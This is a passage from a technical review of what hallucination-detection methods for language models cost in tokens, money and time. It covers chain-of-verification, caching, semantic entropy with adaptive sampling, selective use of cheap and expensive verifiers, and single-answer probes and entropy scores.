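| Answer | 12 | 2,400 | 360 | 1.68 |
| Compare | 12 | 3,600 | 240 | 1.92 |
| Revise | 1 | 2,000 | 350 | 1.50 |
| Total | 34 | 12,850 | 1,830 | 8.80 |

The checked biography takes 34 times as many calls as the draft alone but costs only about eleven times as much, because most of the calls are short. The same tokens would cost 22 cents with GPT-6 Astra and 0.22 cents with Claude Haiku 5.5, but the ratio would stay the same, since output costs five times as much as input with all three models. On CorrectBench's mathematics problems, Chain-of-Verification used only about two and a half times as many tokens as a plain prompt, perhaps because a worked solution is long compared with the questions about it.

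If Opus used 500 reasoning tokens on every call, the draft would cost 1.8 cents and the whole procedure 43 cents, which would raise the ratio to about 24. The more reasoning tokens each call uses, the closer the ratio comes to the number of calls.

For a short question, the comparisons can cost more than the samples. At the same prices, a 20-token answer to a 50-token question costs 0.06 cents, so ten samples cost 0.6 cents. A judgment with a 100-token prompt and a five-token reply costs 0.05 cents. Grouping the answers would cost between 0.9 and 4.5 cents if Opus made all the judgments, and between 0.02 and 0.11 cents if Haiku did.

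### What caching and batch processing save

Many calls begin with the same text, and prompt caching lets the provider reuse its earlier processing of that text. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide, this works only when a later request starts with exactly the same text. Caching lowers the price of repeated input but not of output.

Caching saves the most when several samples share a long document. If Opus 5.5 answers a question about a 25,000-token document and then draws ten samples, the input for the eleven calls costs $1.10 without caching. With caching, the first call stores the document for five minutes at 1.25 times the normal input price, and the other ten read it at 0.05 times the normal price. The total for the document falls to about 18 cents, of which the ten samples account for 5 cents.

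The biography example would probably gain nothing from prompt caching, because its prompts share only a few hundred tokens. Spring (2025), which maintains a widely used Java framework, lists minimum lengths of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens for caching with the Claude models of that year. It also notes that a stored prompt becomes available only after the first response begins. A system that requests all its samples at once therefore pays full price for each. To benefit, it has to send one request first and wait for the response to begin before sending the others.

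Anthropic and OpenAI charge half the usual price for input and output in batch processing, which would lower the cost of the biography example from 8.8 to 4.4 cents. The customer submits the requests and collects the results later. Factor+revise would need five batches in a row, one for each stage. The delay may suit a company checking a large archive, but not a person waiting for a reply.

### Why parallel calls still leave a wait

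A system can shorten the wait by running independent calls in parallel, but this does not reduce the number of tokens it pays for. The twelve verification questions do not depend on one another, so the model can answer them all at the same time. But it must write the draft before it plans the questions, and answer them before it revises the draft. The joint variant has three stages that must run in order, the two-step and factored variants have four, and factor+revise has five.

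Suppose the draft in the priced example takes 8 seconds, the revision takes 7, and every other call takes 2. Running all 34 calls one after another would take 79 seconds. Running each stage's calls at the same time would take 8 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 7 = 21 seconds, more than two and a half times as long as the draft alone. The user may notice the difference even more if the service normally displays answers as the model writes them, because the final text appears only in the last stage.

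Each stage also has to wait for its slowest call. If one call in twenty is unusually slow, the chance that at least one of twelve is slow is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Sharing hardware can cause further delays. *Grounding Probes* (2026) ran two small detectors at the same time on separate graphics cards in one machine. The pair took 33% longer than the ideal, which is the time the slower detector would take on its own.

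Samples for semantic entropy can be generated in parallel with the original answer, so the remaining delay comes from the entailment judgments. Comparing the samples one by one keeps the number of judgments low, but each comparison may have to wait for earlier ones because it depends on the groups formed so far. Judging every pair at once would shorten the wait, but it would always take 90 judgments, even when 18 would have been enough.

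Caching reduces the time it takes to process long prompts as well as their price. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Prompt caching with Claude* (2024), reported cuts in waiting time of up to 85% for such prompts.

### Measured costs

In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues timed their checks on up to 100 examples from each of four datasets, using Llama 3.2 3B on a single graphics card. The table shows the averages. Extra calls and tokens are those needed beyond the original answer.

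| Check | Extra calls per answer | Extra tokens per answer | Seconds per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Verbalised confidence | 1 | 3.2 | 10.9 |
| P(True) | 1 | 68.3 | 173.9 |
| Word overlap between samples | 5 | 224.3 | 435.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | 5 | 224.3 | 441.1 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 224.3 | 443.8 |

The times follow the number of generated tokens much more closely than the number of calls. Verbalised confidence and P(True) each took one extra call, but P(True) took sixteen times as long because the model wrote a longer reply. The three checks that used samples took almost the same time, although semantic entropy also grouped the samples by meaning. With a small entailment model, grouping added less than 10 seconds, so nearly all the time was spent generating the samples.

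Semantic entropy probably takes about six times as long as perplexity when the time to write the original answers is included. The measured times differ by a factor of about a hundred, but they seem to leave out those answers, which a system has to write in either case. Five rounds of samples took about 435 seconds, so one round of answers probably took about 87. Adding that round would bring the totals to roughly 531 seconds for semantic entropy and 92 for perplexity. Another table, in *HalluSAE* (2026), gives a similar comparison, with perplexity at 1.1 times the cost of an unchecked answer and SelfCheckGPT with five samples at 5.0 times.

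These times come from one machine and may not apply to others. The 5.1 seconds listed for one check also looks inconsistent with the other times, since that check uses the same five samples. The figure may leave out the time needed to write them.

More computation does not reliably make a check better. In *OpenHalDet*, perplexity did better than semantic entropy, which takes more computation. *HalluJudge* (2026) compares four ways of asking a model whether a code-review comment fits the code. The simplest, a direct question, used the fewest tokens and came second in performance. Adding worked examples or several steps of reasoning used more tokens and gave worse results. The direct question used about 3,000 input tokens and 85 output tokens. At Opus 5.5's prices, the input would account for almost nine-tenths of the cost, so shortening the reply would save little.

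*NCV* (2025) reports that taking a vote over eight checks slightly improved the detection of errors in a model's reasoning. F1 rose from 45.2 to 49.3, while the average number of tokens rose about ninefold, from 177 to 1,619.

### A verifier for database designs

A study of database design shows more clearly how much an added verification stage uses in resources. In *On the Limitations of Large Language Models for Conceptual Database Modeling*, Félix, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1 and Qwen-3 to design databases from three increasingly complex written descriptions of a hospital's staff, patients and visitors. They scored each design on a checklist of 26 criteria.

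In the first version, the prompt contained one worked example. In the second, the model was prompted to reason through five steps, the last of which was to check the design it had produced. In the third, the model then received its design and the original description in a new call and looked for errors under six headings. A final call produced a corrected design. Unlike in factored verification, the model always saw the draft when checking it.

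| GPT-5.1 | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Checklist score | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example | 2,854 | 2,861 | $0.032 | 47.4% | 33.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2,608 | 8,561 | $0.089 | 59.0% | 26.7% |
| Reasoning and verifier | 13,597 | 21,793 | $0.235 | 65.4% | 33.3% |

With the verifier, the cost was 2.6 times that of reasoning alone and 7.3 times that of the simplest prompt. Input tokens rose fivefold because the later calls had to include the description and the design again, but output still accounted for about 93% of the final cost. Resending text makes up a smaller share of the cost when the model responds with a long design than when it returns a one-word verdict.

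The average score rose by 6.4 points, equivalent to fewer than two of the 26 criteria. None of the differences between the prompts was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only three descriptions. Completeness, which measures whether the design covers the required people, records and rules, was no higher than with the simplest prompt. For Qwen-3, completeness was zero with and without the verifier.

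The extra stage cost about 15 cents per design, which a company might gladly pay to fix even one serious fault. But the corrected designs still lacked essential parts, so a specialist would have had to review them anyway. The verifier could therefore save money only by shortening that review, and the researchers did not measure whether it did.

### Why a system cannot simply draw fewer samples

Semantic entropy takes less computation with two samples than with ten, but two samples are more likely to agree by chance. Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and a second answer 20% of the time. The probability that *n* samples all agree is 0.8ⁿ + 0.2ⁿ, which is 0.68 for two samples, 0.33 for five and 0.11 for ten. If the more common answer is wrong, a check with two samples will detect no disagreement about two-thirds of the time.

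| How often the model gives the second answer | 2 samples | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |

The first few samples help most. In the 20% case, two samples reveal the disagreement 32% of the time, five reveal it 67% of the time and ten reveal it 89% of the time. The last five samples use as many tokens as the first five but add only 22 percentage points. Stopping at five uses fewer tokens per disagreement found but misses more errors, so the right number of samples depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

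Fewer samples also make the score coarser. Two samples can only agree or differ, so a system that uses two cannot set a threshold between slight and serious disagreement. Sorting five samples into groups that agree can give 7 different combinations of group sizes, and sorting ten can give 42. Scores for whole passages suffer less because they average over many sentences, which may be why SelfCheckGPT did nearly as well with 4 samples as with 20.

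### The cost of each error caught

A check has to run on right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are wrong, and a check detects 60% of those errors but uses as much computation per question as generating ten answers. Over 100 questions, the check uses as much computation as generating 1,000 answers and catches three errors, which is about 333 answers' worth of computation per error caught.

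In general, a check uses *c*/(*er*) answers' worth of computation per error caught, where *c* is the computation for one check, measured in answers, *e* is the model's error rate and *r* is the share of errors the check detects. The same check would use 83 answers' worth per error caught if the model were wrong 20% of the time, and 1,667 if it were wrong 1% of the time. As models improve, a check that runs on every answer uses more computation for each error it finds, even if the computation per run stays the same.

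Whether 333 answers per error caught is too many depends on what each answer costs. A short answer from Opus 5.5 costs 0.06 cents, so 333 of them cost about 20 cents, which is little to pay for catching a wrong drug target. An answer that includes 10,000 tokens of reasoning costs about 20 cents, which raises the cost per error caught to $67.

If the check also flags 10% of the correct answers, it raises about three false alarms for each error it catches, and someone has to review those too.

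In this example, 95% of the checking is done on answers that had no errors. Coding agents have the same problem, because they take many actions in a row and only some contain errors. In the tests for *StateMirror* (2026), language models judged each action before the agent carried it out. They took a median of 14.5 to 17.7 seconds and used between 1,900 and 19,200 tokens per action, whether or not it contained an error. Over 100 actions, that would add 24 to 30 minutes of waiting. StateMirror itself inspects the agent's workspace without calling a model, which takes a median of 1.5 milliseconds and no tokens.

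## Sampling less and checking only the answers that need it

Two or three samples are often enough to settle on an answer, so a system that draws ten for every question can save computation by stopping early. It can also run a check that needs little computation on every answer, and a more intensive check only on the doubtful ones. Both methods give the least scrutiny to answers that look certain, including wrong ones.

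### Estimating entropy from a few answers

Count-based semantic entropy is zero whether two samples match or a hundred do, even though a hundred matching samples are much stronger evidence that the model is certain. Small samples also tend to make the entropy look too low because they miss rarer meanings, as *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found on four datasets.

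Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, keep a probability distribution over the possible values of the entropy. The mean of this distribution is their estimate of the entropy, and its variance measures how uncertain that estimate is. The system draws answers one at a time, updates the distribution after each, and stops once the variance is at or below a chosen limit.

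The calculation begins with the probabilities of the different meanings. Suppose a question has *K* possible meanings, and *c*ⱼ of the answers so far have meaning *j*. The researchers describe what they know about the probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for a set of unknown probabilities that add up to one:

Dirichlet(α + *c*₁, …, α + *c*_K).

The constant α acts as a count of imaginary answers added to each meaning, so a meaning that has not appeared yet still gets some probability. Each possible set of probabilities has an entropy, so a distribution over these sets gives a distribution over entropies.

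Suppose there are two possible meanings and α is 1. After two matching answers, the expected entropy is 0.46 nats with a standard deviation of 0.20. After ten, these fall to 0.25 and 0.16. Counting alone narrows the estimate slowly, because even ten matching answers don't rule out a second answer that the model gives one time in ten.

Token probabilities can narrow the range of possible entropies much faster. If the model gave its first answer a probability of 0.95, all other answers together have a probability of at most 0.05. With two possible meanings, the entropy then cannot exceed 0.20 nats, and one sample may be enough. A meaning must be at least as probable as the total probability of the different sampled answers that express it. Ciosek and colleagues exclude any set of probabilities that breaks this rule, and they found this step essential for good results.

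In practice, nobody knows how many meanings a question has, so the researchers used 200 training questions per dataset to estimate how common each number was, then averaged over the possible numbers.

They tested three models on four sets of questions. With two samples per question, their estimate had an average AUROC of 0.749, compared with 0.677 for count-based semantic entropy. With five samples, the averages were 0.781 and 0.765. Every question got the same number of samples in this comparison, so the gain came entirely from the better estimate.

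In the main experiment, harder questions got more samples. The method needed 59% as many samples as ordinary semantic entropy to reach the same AUROC, according to the paper's text, or 53%, according to the abstract by Ciosek and colleagues in the journal's listing. At either rate, a check that used ten samples would need only five or six. The advantage over methods that don't use semantic entropy was less consistent. With Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, the method needed at least three samples to beat P(True) and the probability of a single answer.

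### Steering the model towards other answers

Ordinary sampling may repeat the same meaning several times before it produces a new one. *Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar distribution over entropies but also pushes the model towards answers it has not given yet.

Their system starts with one answer and measures how important each token is by removing it and comparing the shortened answer with the original. In "The drug targets G12C", removing "G12C", the name of a mutation, changes the meaning far more than removing "The". The system then calculates the answer's perplexity, giving important tokens more weight. If "G12C" were the only important token and the model had given it a probability of 0.5, the weighted perplexity would be 1/0.5, or 2.

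This number, λ, sets the prior on the number of meanings, which is what the system assumes before it has seen a second answer. The prior is a Poisson distribution:

*p*(*K*) = λᴷ e^(−λ) / *K*!

With λ = 2, the expected number of meanings is about two. If the model had given the mutation a probability of only 0.1, λ would be 10, and the expected number would be much higher. This prior depends on the question and needs no training data, unlike the single prior that Ciosek and colleagues learn for a whole dataset.

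To get the next answer, the system picks an earlier one at random and replaces an important token with one of the three most likely alternatives, such as G12D in place of G12C. The model then writes the rest. These answers would be overrepresented if they counted in full, so the system weights each one by the probability the model had given the substituted token. If G12D had a probability of 0.1, the new answer adds 0.1 to the count for its meaning. The system then rescales the totals so that they still grow with the number of samples, updates the distribution and stops if the variance is below the limit.

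Sun and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA with parts of the method removed. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Version | Two samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard semantic entropy | 0.759 | 0.866 |
| New estimate, same number of samples for every question | 0.798 | 0.885 |
| Full method without a prior for each question | 0.812 | 0.878 |
| Full method without forced changes | 0.823 | 0.892 |
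| Full method | 0.855 | 0.913 |

With two samples, the full method did almost as well as standard semantic entropy with five. These sample counts are averages, because the researchers set the variance limit to match a given budget. On CoQA, which supplies a passage with each question, many questions needed only one or two samples. On the harder SimpleQA, most questions used close to the average number. The full method had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 comparisons across three models and four question sets, and its lead was larger with two samples than with five.

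The way Sun and colleagues labelled errors may favour methods that measure disagreement. They drew three answers to each question and counted the question as hallucinated if any answer contradicted the reference. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, all three answers will be right only 51% of the time, so this rule would label about half of such questions as hallucinated. Standard semantic entropy benefits too, so the rule probably exaggerates the lead over semantic entropy less than the lead over P(True), which scored 0.714 in the same test.

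### What early stopping requires

Both adaptive methods rely on token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold. Without them, a system could still use the Dirichlet distribution with counts alone, but it would need more samples to reach a confident estimate. The forced changes also require a service that lets the customer write the beginning of an answer for the model to continue.

Drawing fewer samples can also take longer. A system that always draws ten samples can request them all at once, but an adaptive one has to examine each answer before deciding whether to draw another. Five samples in a row may therefore take several times as long as ten in parallel. Drawing them in small batches would be a compromise.

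The system stops sampling earliest when the model seems most certain, including when it keeps repeating the same error. Li and colleagues found such identical hallucinations in an instruction-tuned model. Stopping early makes an error easier to miss if it appears in most samples but not all. If the error appears every time, more samples wouldn't reveal it either.

### Using probabilities without grouping the answers

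Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, drop the comparison of meanings altogether. Their method, PRO, generates ten answers, keeps the most probable ones and calculates an uncertainty score from their probabilities. If the *K* answers it keeps have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_K, from highest to lowest, the score is

PRO = −ln *p*_K − Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *p*_K).

The formula gives the lowest entropy over wordings that is consistent with those probabilities. No answer outside the top *K* can be more probable than *p*_K, so each one contributes at least −ln *p*_K nats per unit of probability. Suppose the top three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. They contribute 0.35, 0.32 and 0.23 nats. The remaining answers have a total probability of 0.2 and contribute at least 0.2 × −ln 0.1, or 0.46 nats. The score is the total, 1.36 nats.

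Very improbable answers can add noise, so PRO ignores those with a probability below a cut-off. In the example, a cut-off of 0.2 would keep only the first two answers and give a score of 1.15. Nguyen and colleagues chose the cut-off for each model and dataset using about 100 questions with known answers. The best values ranged from 0.05 to 0.90, and they suggest 0.4 when no such questions are available.

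Across 15 combinations of model and question set, PRO had an average AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.618 for semantic entropy. PRO had the best score, or tied for it, in 11 of the 15. Semantic density, which measures similarity in meaning without sorting answers into groups, averaged 0.709 and was clearly better than PRO for Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, with 0.862 against 0.802.

PRO saves little computation because it still generates ten answers, and the grouping it skips takes little time with a small entailment model, as the timings in *OpenHalDet* showed. Using only the probability of the most likely answer would save more. That method averaged 0.715 in the same tests, just over two points below PRO.

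Answer length may explain part of PRO's lead. PRO multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so longer answers tend to look more uncertain, and ROUGE-L, which the researchers used to label errors, tends to mark long answers as wrong. PRO stayed ahead at all five ROUGE-L thresholds they tried with one model on science questions, but changing the threshold does not remove the effect of length. PRO also treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, the problem that semantic entropy was designed to solve.

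### Reserving the expensive check for doubtful answers

A system can also use a signal that takes little compute to decide which answers need a different, more demanding check, such as factored verification, a web search or a human review. The signal might be the probability of the answer, a small model's rating, or the output of a probe like the one that Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained to estimate semantic entropy from a single answer. The best citation checker in *HALLMARK* worked this way, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging only the references that a database program could not settle.

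*Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) presents an earlier method that finds the best combination of checks for a fixed budget. Selective checking instead varies the amount of checking from one answer to the next.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, and 200 of them are wrong. One check uses 0.1 units of compute per answer, and a second uses 1 unit and makes no mistakes. The system accepts answers that score high on the first check, rejects those that score low and sends the rest to the second check.

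| Cheap score | Right answers | Wrong answers | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 672 | 28 | Accepts them |
| Middle | 120 | 100 | Runs the expensive check |
| Low | 8 | 72 | Rejects them |

The light checks use 100 units and the 220 heavy ones use 220. The total of 320 is 68% less than the 1,000 needed to run the heavy check on every answer. This approach lets 28 wrong answers through and withholds 8 right ones. Of the 820 answers the user receives, 96.6% are right, compared with 80% without any check.

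In practice, the more compute-intensive check also makes mistakes. If it missed a fifth of the errors, 20 of the 100 wrong answers in the middle group would also get through, for a total of 48. Running it on all 1,000 answers would let 40 through, so selective checking would add only 8 errors. The saving depends just as much on how much compute the lighter check uses. At 0.5 units per answer, total compute would be 720 units.

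Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, prove that the best possible rule uses two thresholds when the quick check's score is calibrated. Suppose running the thorough check counts as a loss of 1 unit, accepting a wrong answer as a loss of 10 and rejecting a right one as a loss of 4. If an answer has a probability *w* of being right, the average loss is 10(1 − *w*) for accepting it and 4*w* for rejecting it. Accepting has the lowest average loss when *w* is above 0.9, and rejecting does when *w* is below 0.25. Between those thresholds, running the thorough check does.

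Selective checking avoids many thorough checks only if most of the quick check's scores fall near 0 or 1. In a test with small Sudoku puzzles, Kiyani and colleagues had a model fill in one digit at a time. Checking every digit with the thorough method solved 44.2% of the puzzles and took 5.32 thorough checks per puzzle. Selective checking solved 43.1% with 2.87, and the quick check alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest problems in MATH, where the quick check's scores were less decisive, selective checking reached 60% accuracy with 2 thorough checks per problem, compared with 63.5% for 2.8.

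### Choosing between cheap verifiers as questions arrive

A threshold that works for one set of questions may fail on another. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) considers a system that receives a stream of questions whose subject and difficulty can change without warning. The system has several cheap verifiers with different prices and an expensive check, called the oracle, which Hajihashemi and Shen assume is always right. The aim is to keep costs low while limiting the share of wrong answers the system accepts and the share of right answers it rejects.

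For each answer, the system picks one verifier at random, favouring those that have done well so far. The verifier rates the answer from 0 to 1. The system also calculates what share of the model's other answers to the same question agree with this one, and combines that share with the rating using a formula it refits as it learns more. It compares the combined score with that verifier's two thresholds, then accepts the answer, rejects it or asks the oracle.

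Besides the answers with middling scores, the system sends the oracle a small random share of both the accepted and the rejected answers, an idea from Kiyani and colleagues. Without these spot checks, the system would get no feedback on whether the answers it accepted were right. In this version, a spot check changes only later decisions, so the system does not withdraw an accepted answer even if the check finds it wrong.

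Each oracle result can move a threshold. When the oracle finds a wrong answer, the acceptance threshold τ changes to

τ + η(*a* − α)/*q*,

where *a* is 1 if the score was above the threshold and 0 otherwise, α is the target share of wrong answers accepted, η is the step size, and *q* is the probability with which the system consulted the oracle. With a target of 20% and a step size of 0.01, a wrong answer found among the accepted ones by a 10% spot check raises the threshold by 0.01 × 0.8/0.1, or 0.08. A wrong answer in the middle group, where the system always asks, lowers it by 0.002. Dividing by *q* makes up for the errors that spot checks miss. On average, the movements cancel out when exactly 20% of the wrong answers score above the threshold. A similar rule uses right answers to adjust the rejection threshold.

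The system also updates its preference for each verifier, and the higher a verifier's loss, the less likely the system is to choose it again. The loss is a weighted sum of the verifier's price and the squared difference between its score and the truth. Hajihashemi and Shen prove that the expected extra loss, compared with the best single verifier in hindsight, grows no faster than the square root of the number of answers. The bound on extra loss per answer therefore halves when the number of answers quadruples.

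### How much the guarantee promises

Hajihashemi and Shen also prove a limit on errors that holds for any stream of questions and any verifiers. With probability 1 − δ, the share of wrong answers accepted is at most the target plus a margin. For a single verifier that has judged *N* wrong answers, the margin is

(1 + 2η/*q*)/(η*N*) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(*Nq*)) + ln(4/δ)/(3*Nq*),

where *q* is now the lowest probability of a spot check. The margin can be very large. With a step size of 0.05, spot checks on 10% of answers and a confidence of 95%, it is about 0.60 after 400 wrong answers. A target of 20% then guarantees only that no more than 80% get through. After 10,000 wrong answers, the margin is about 0.10. Dividing the answers among several verifiers makes it larger.

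In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each problem. The two small verifiers were Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and a query to them counted as 0.1 and 0.2 of an oracle query, respectively. The target for both kinds of error was 20%. The table compares the full system with the method of Kiyani and colleagues, which used one verifier.

| Test | Verifier | Problems solved | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Oracle use | Cost per answer |
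|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1.5B | 80.25% | 40.3% | 4.1% | 19.3% | 0.293 |
| TriviaQA | 3B | 80.50% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 14.5% | 0.345 |
| TriviaQA | Both | 83.25% | 19.9% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 0.278 |
| MATH | 1.5B | 67.75% | 76.6% | 8.5% | 27.1% | 0.371 |
| MATH | 3B | 69.75% | 58.5% | 8.1% | 14.3% | 0.343 |
| MATH | Both | 73.25% | 16.5% | 19.2% | 19.5% | 0.308 |

The full system met both targets on these tests and two others, which used logic puzzles and algebra. On TriviaQA, it cost 72% less than checking every answer with the oracle and solved 11 more of the 400 problems than the better single verifier. The single verifiers had the same target and a similar guarantee but accepted up to 76.6% of wrong answers on MATH, which shows that the guarantee can be of little use over a few hundred problems.

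The gain may come from agreement among the five answers rather than from choosing between verifiers. The single-verifier systems apparently did not use agreement, and on MATH both verifiers gave even wrong answers an average rating of about 0.83. Agreement may therefore have supplied most of the useful information, but the experiments do not test it separately. Using agreement also adds computation that the table leaves out, because the system must generate all five answers from the start. A system that doesn't use it can wait to generate a second answer until it rejects the first.

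The reported costs on MATH are also hard to reconcile with the paper's account of how often the system chose each verifier. Subtracting oracle use from the total leaves 0.113 per answer, which would mean the smaller verifier handled about 87% of answers. But according to the paper, the system chose that verifier with an average probability of 55% on easy problems and 19% on hard ones. Those probabilities would put the total cost between 0.34 and 0.38, no lower than with the larger verifier alone.

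The oracle was also unusually reliable. For the logic and algebra problems, it was a program with the correct solutions. For MATH, the printed prompt gives GPT-4o the correct answer and asks whether the model's answer matches it. A system in ordinary use has no answer key, so whatever it used as an oracle would miss some errors, and the system might learn the wrong thresholds as a result.

A system that meets its target does so only on average. If two-thirds of the wrong answers concerned familiar subjects, the system could accept 5% of those and 50% of the wrong answers on difficult subjects, and still average 20%. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest thresholds that depend on the question as well as the score.

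Consistent errors are a particular risk when the score used to decide which answers to check depends partly on agreement between samples. If all five answers name the same wrong drug target, the score is likely to be high and the system will probably accept the answer without sending it to the oracle. Spot checks on 5% of accepted answers would find about one such error in 20. That may be enough to estimate how common these errors are, but the other 19 would still reach the user.

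## Replacing repeated prompts with internal signals or training

Even a system that stops sampling early needs extra answers for difficult questions. Some researchers try to avoid these extra answers by measuring uncertainty in the computation that produces a single answer. Others train the model to check its own draft as it writes. These methods do much of the work in advance, and most require access that customers of commercial models often don't have.

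### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

While a language model reads and writes, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tested whether the hidden states behind one answer could show how much the model's answers would vary if it answered again. They trained a probe in four steps:

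1. For each training question, the model writes its most likely answer, and the software saves the hidden state at one token.
2. The model writes ten more answers at temperature 1, and the software calculates their count-based semantic entropy.
3. The software labels each question's entropy as high or low, choosing the boundary that leaves the least variation within each group.
4. A simple classifier learns to predict the label from the hidden state. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

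For a new question, the system needs only one answer and the probe, which takes almost no time to run. Training the probe does not require knowing the correct answers to the training questions. For short answers, Kossen and colleagues used 2,000 examples, which required 20,000 samples. Checking 2,000 users' questions with full semantic entropy would take as many, so a busy service would soon save more samples than it used for training. The service would have to repeat this preparation for each new model, because hidden states differ between models. It would also need access to those hidden states, which commercial services do not normally provide.

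The probe predicted whether semantic entropy was high with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95. These scores do not measure how well it finds wrong answers. Some of the highest scores were for Llama 2 7B on biomedical questions, probably because many of those questions had yes-or-no answers. Such answers can't vary much in meaning, so the probe could do well just by recognising the type of question.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the probe tracks uncertainty. When the researchers gave Llama 2 7B passages containing the answers to trivia questions, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50 nats. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training had included no such passages.

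The probe worked almost as well on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. A system could use this early estimate to search for documents or abstain without first generating an answer.

The probe was worse than full semantic entropy at finding wrong answers, both on the kinds of question in its training data and on new ones. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs for a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B.

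| Check | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The gap was 16 points on trivia but only 4 to 6 on the two medical tests, where semantic entropy itself was weaker. A consistent error has low semantic entropy, so the probe also learns from its training labels to classify it as safe.

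### Why probes can fail on a new subject

Researchers can instead train a probe on answers marked right or wrong. Tan and colleagues found that such a correctness probe can detect consistent errors. However, it may do much worse on unfamiliar subjects.

Kossen and colleagues' semantic entropy probe and correctness probe did about equally well on question sets like those they were trained on. On new sets, the semantic entropy probe was ahead by an average of 2 to 10 AUROC points, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that a correctness probe may learn which subjects the model tends to get right or wrong, which is of little use on new question sets.

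Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, try to remove this information about the subject. They take the hidden state at the end of the question, *h*_Q, and the one at the end of the answer, *h*_A, and subtract the part of *h*_A that points in the same direction as *h*_Q:

*v* = *h*_A − (*h*_A · *h*_Q / |*h*_Q|²) *h*_Q.

If hidden states had only two numbers, with (2, 0) for the question and (3, 4) for the answer, the formula would subtract (3, 0) from the answer's state and leave (0, 4). The researchers trained the probe on this remainder. In a second version, they also gave it the question's hidden state.

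The table shows AUROCs on biomedical questions from BioASQ, averaged over four models with 2 to 30 billion parameters. SAPLMA is an ordinary correctness probe. The last column gives results for probes trained only on trivia, Wikipedia passages and Google queries.

| Probe | Trained on biomedical questions | Trained on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Question direction removed | 0.78 | 0.76 |
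| Question direction removed, question state added | 0.84 | 0.71 |

SAPLMA lost most of its value when the subject changed, but removing the question direction limited the loss to about two points. Adding the question's hidden state helped on familiar subjects but made the probe less reliable on new ones. Comparing ten samples required no training and averaged 0.78, slightly better than the best transferred probe. The experiment tested only one new subject, biomedicine, and the probe may transfer less well to others.

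### Using the probabilities of one answer

Perplexity uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, while token entropy also takes into account how the model divided the rest of the probability at each step. In the Bank of Canada example, where the three possible next words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the token entropy is 0.90 nats whichever word the software picks.

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, argue that the average token entropy also discards useful information. An answer may contain one very uncertain token, such as the name of a mutation, among many predictable ones. Their Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) therefore combines the average with the highest value:

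CES = √(*F*(average) × *F*(highest)),

where *F*(*x*) is the share of tokens in a set of reference answers with an entropy of *x* or less. Suppose an answer has an average token entropy of 0.4 nats and a maximum of 1.5. If 70% of the reference tokens have an entropy of 0.4 or less and 95% have 1.5 or less, the score is √(0.70 × 0.95), or 0.82.

Ideally, the reference answers would all be correct, but unchecked answers worked just as well, so the method needs no labels. It requires the probabilities of at least the most likely tokens at each step.

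The researchers tested CES with six open models and four of OpenAI's GPT models on eight question sets. CES had an average rank of 6.29 among 17 methods, where the best was 6.16, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of semantic entropy and several other sampling methods. The table averages the published AUROCs over the eight question sets for two of the models. Kernel language entropy is another measure of how much samples differ in meaning.

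| Check | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| CES | 0.665 | 0.678 |
| Perplexity | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| Semantic entropy, count-based | 0.655 | 0.624 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.675 | 0.640 |

All the scores are modest, and for these two models CES was only about half a point better than perplexity. The evidence for using the probabilities of a single answer is therefore stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

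Villani and colleagues prove that CES makes fewer mistakes as answers get longer, but the proof assumes that an answer's token entropies are independent draws from one distribution, which is only roughly true. They warn that CES is weak on answers of fewer than ten tokens, which include many answers to factual questions. CES also can't detect errors that the model writes with the same confidence as correct answers.

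### How much length alone can predict

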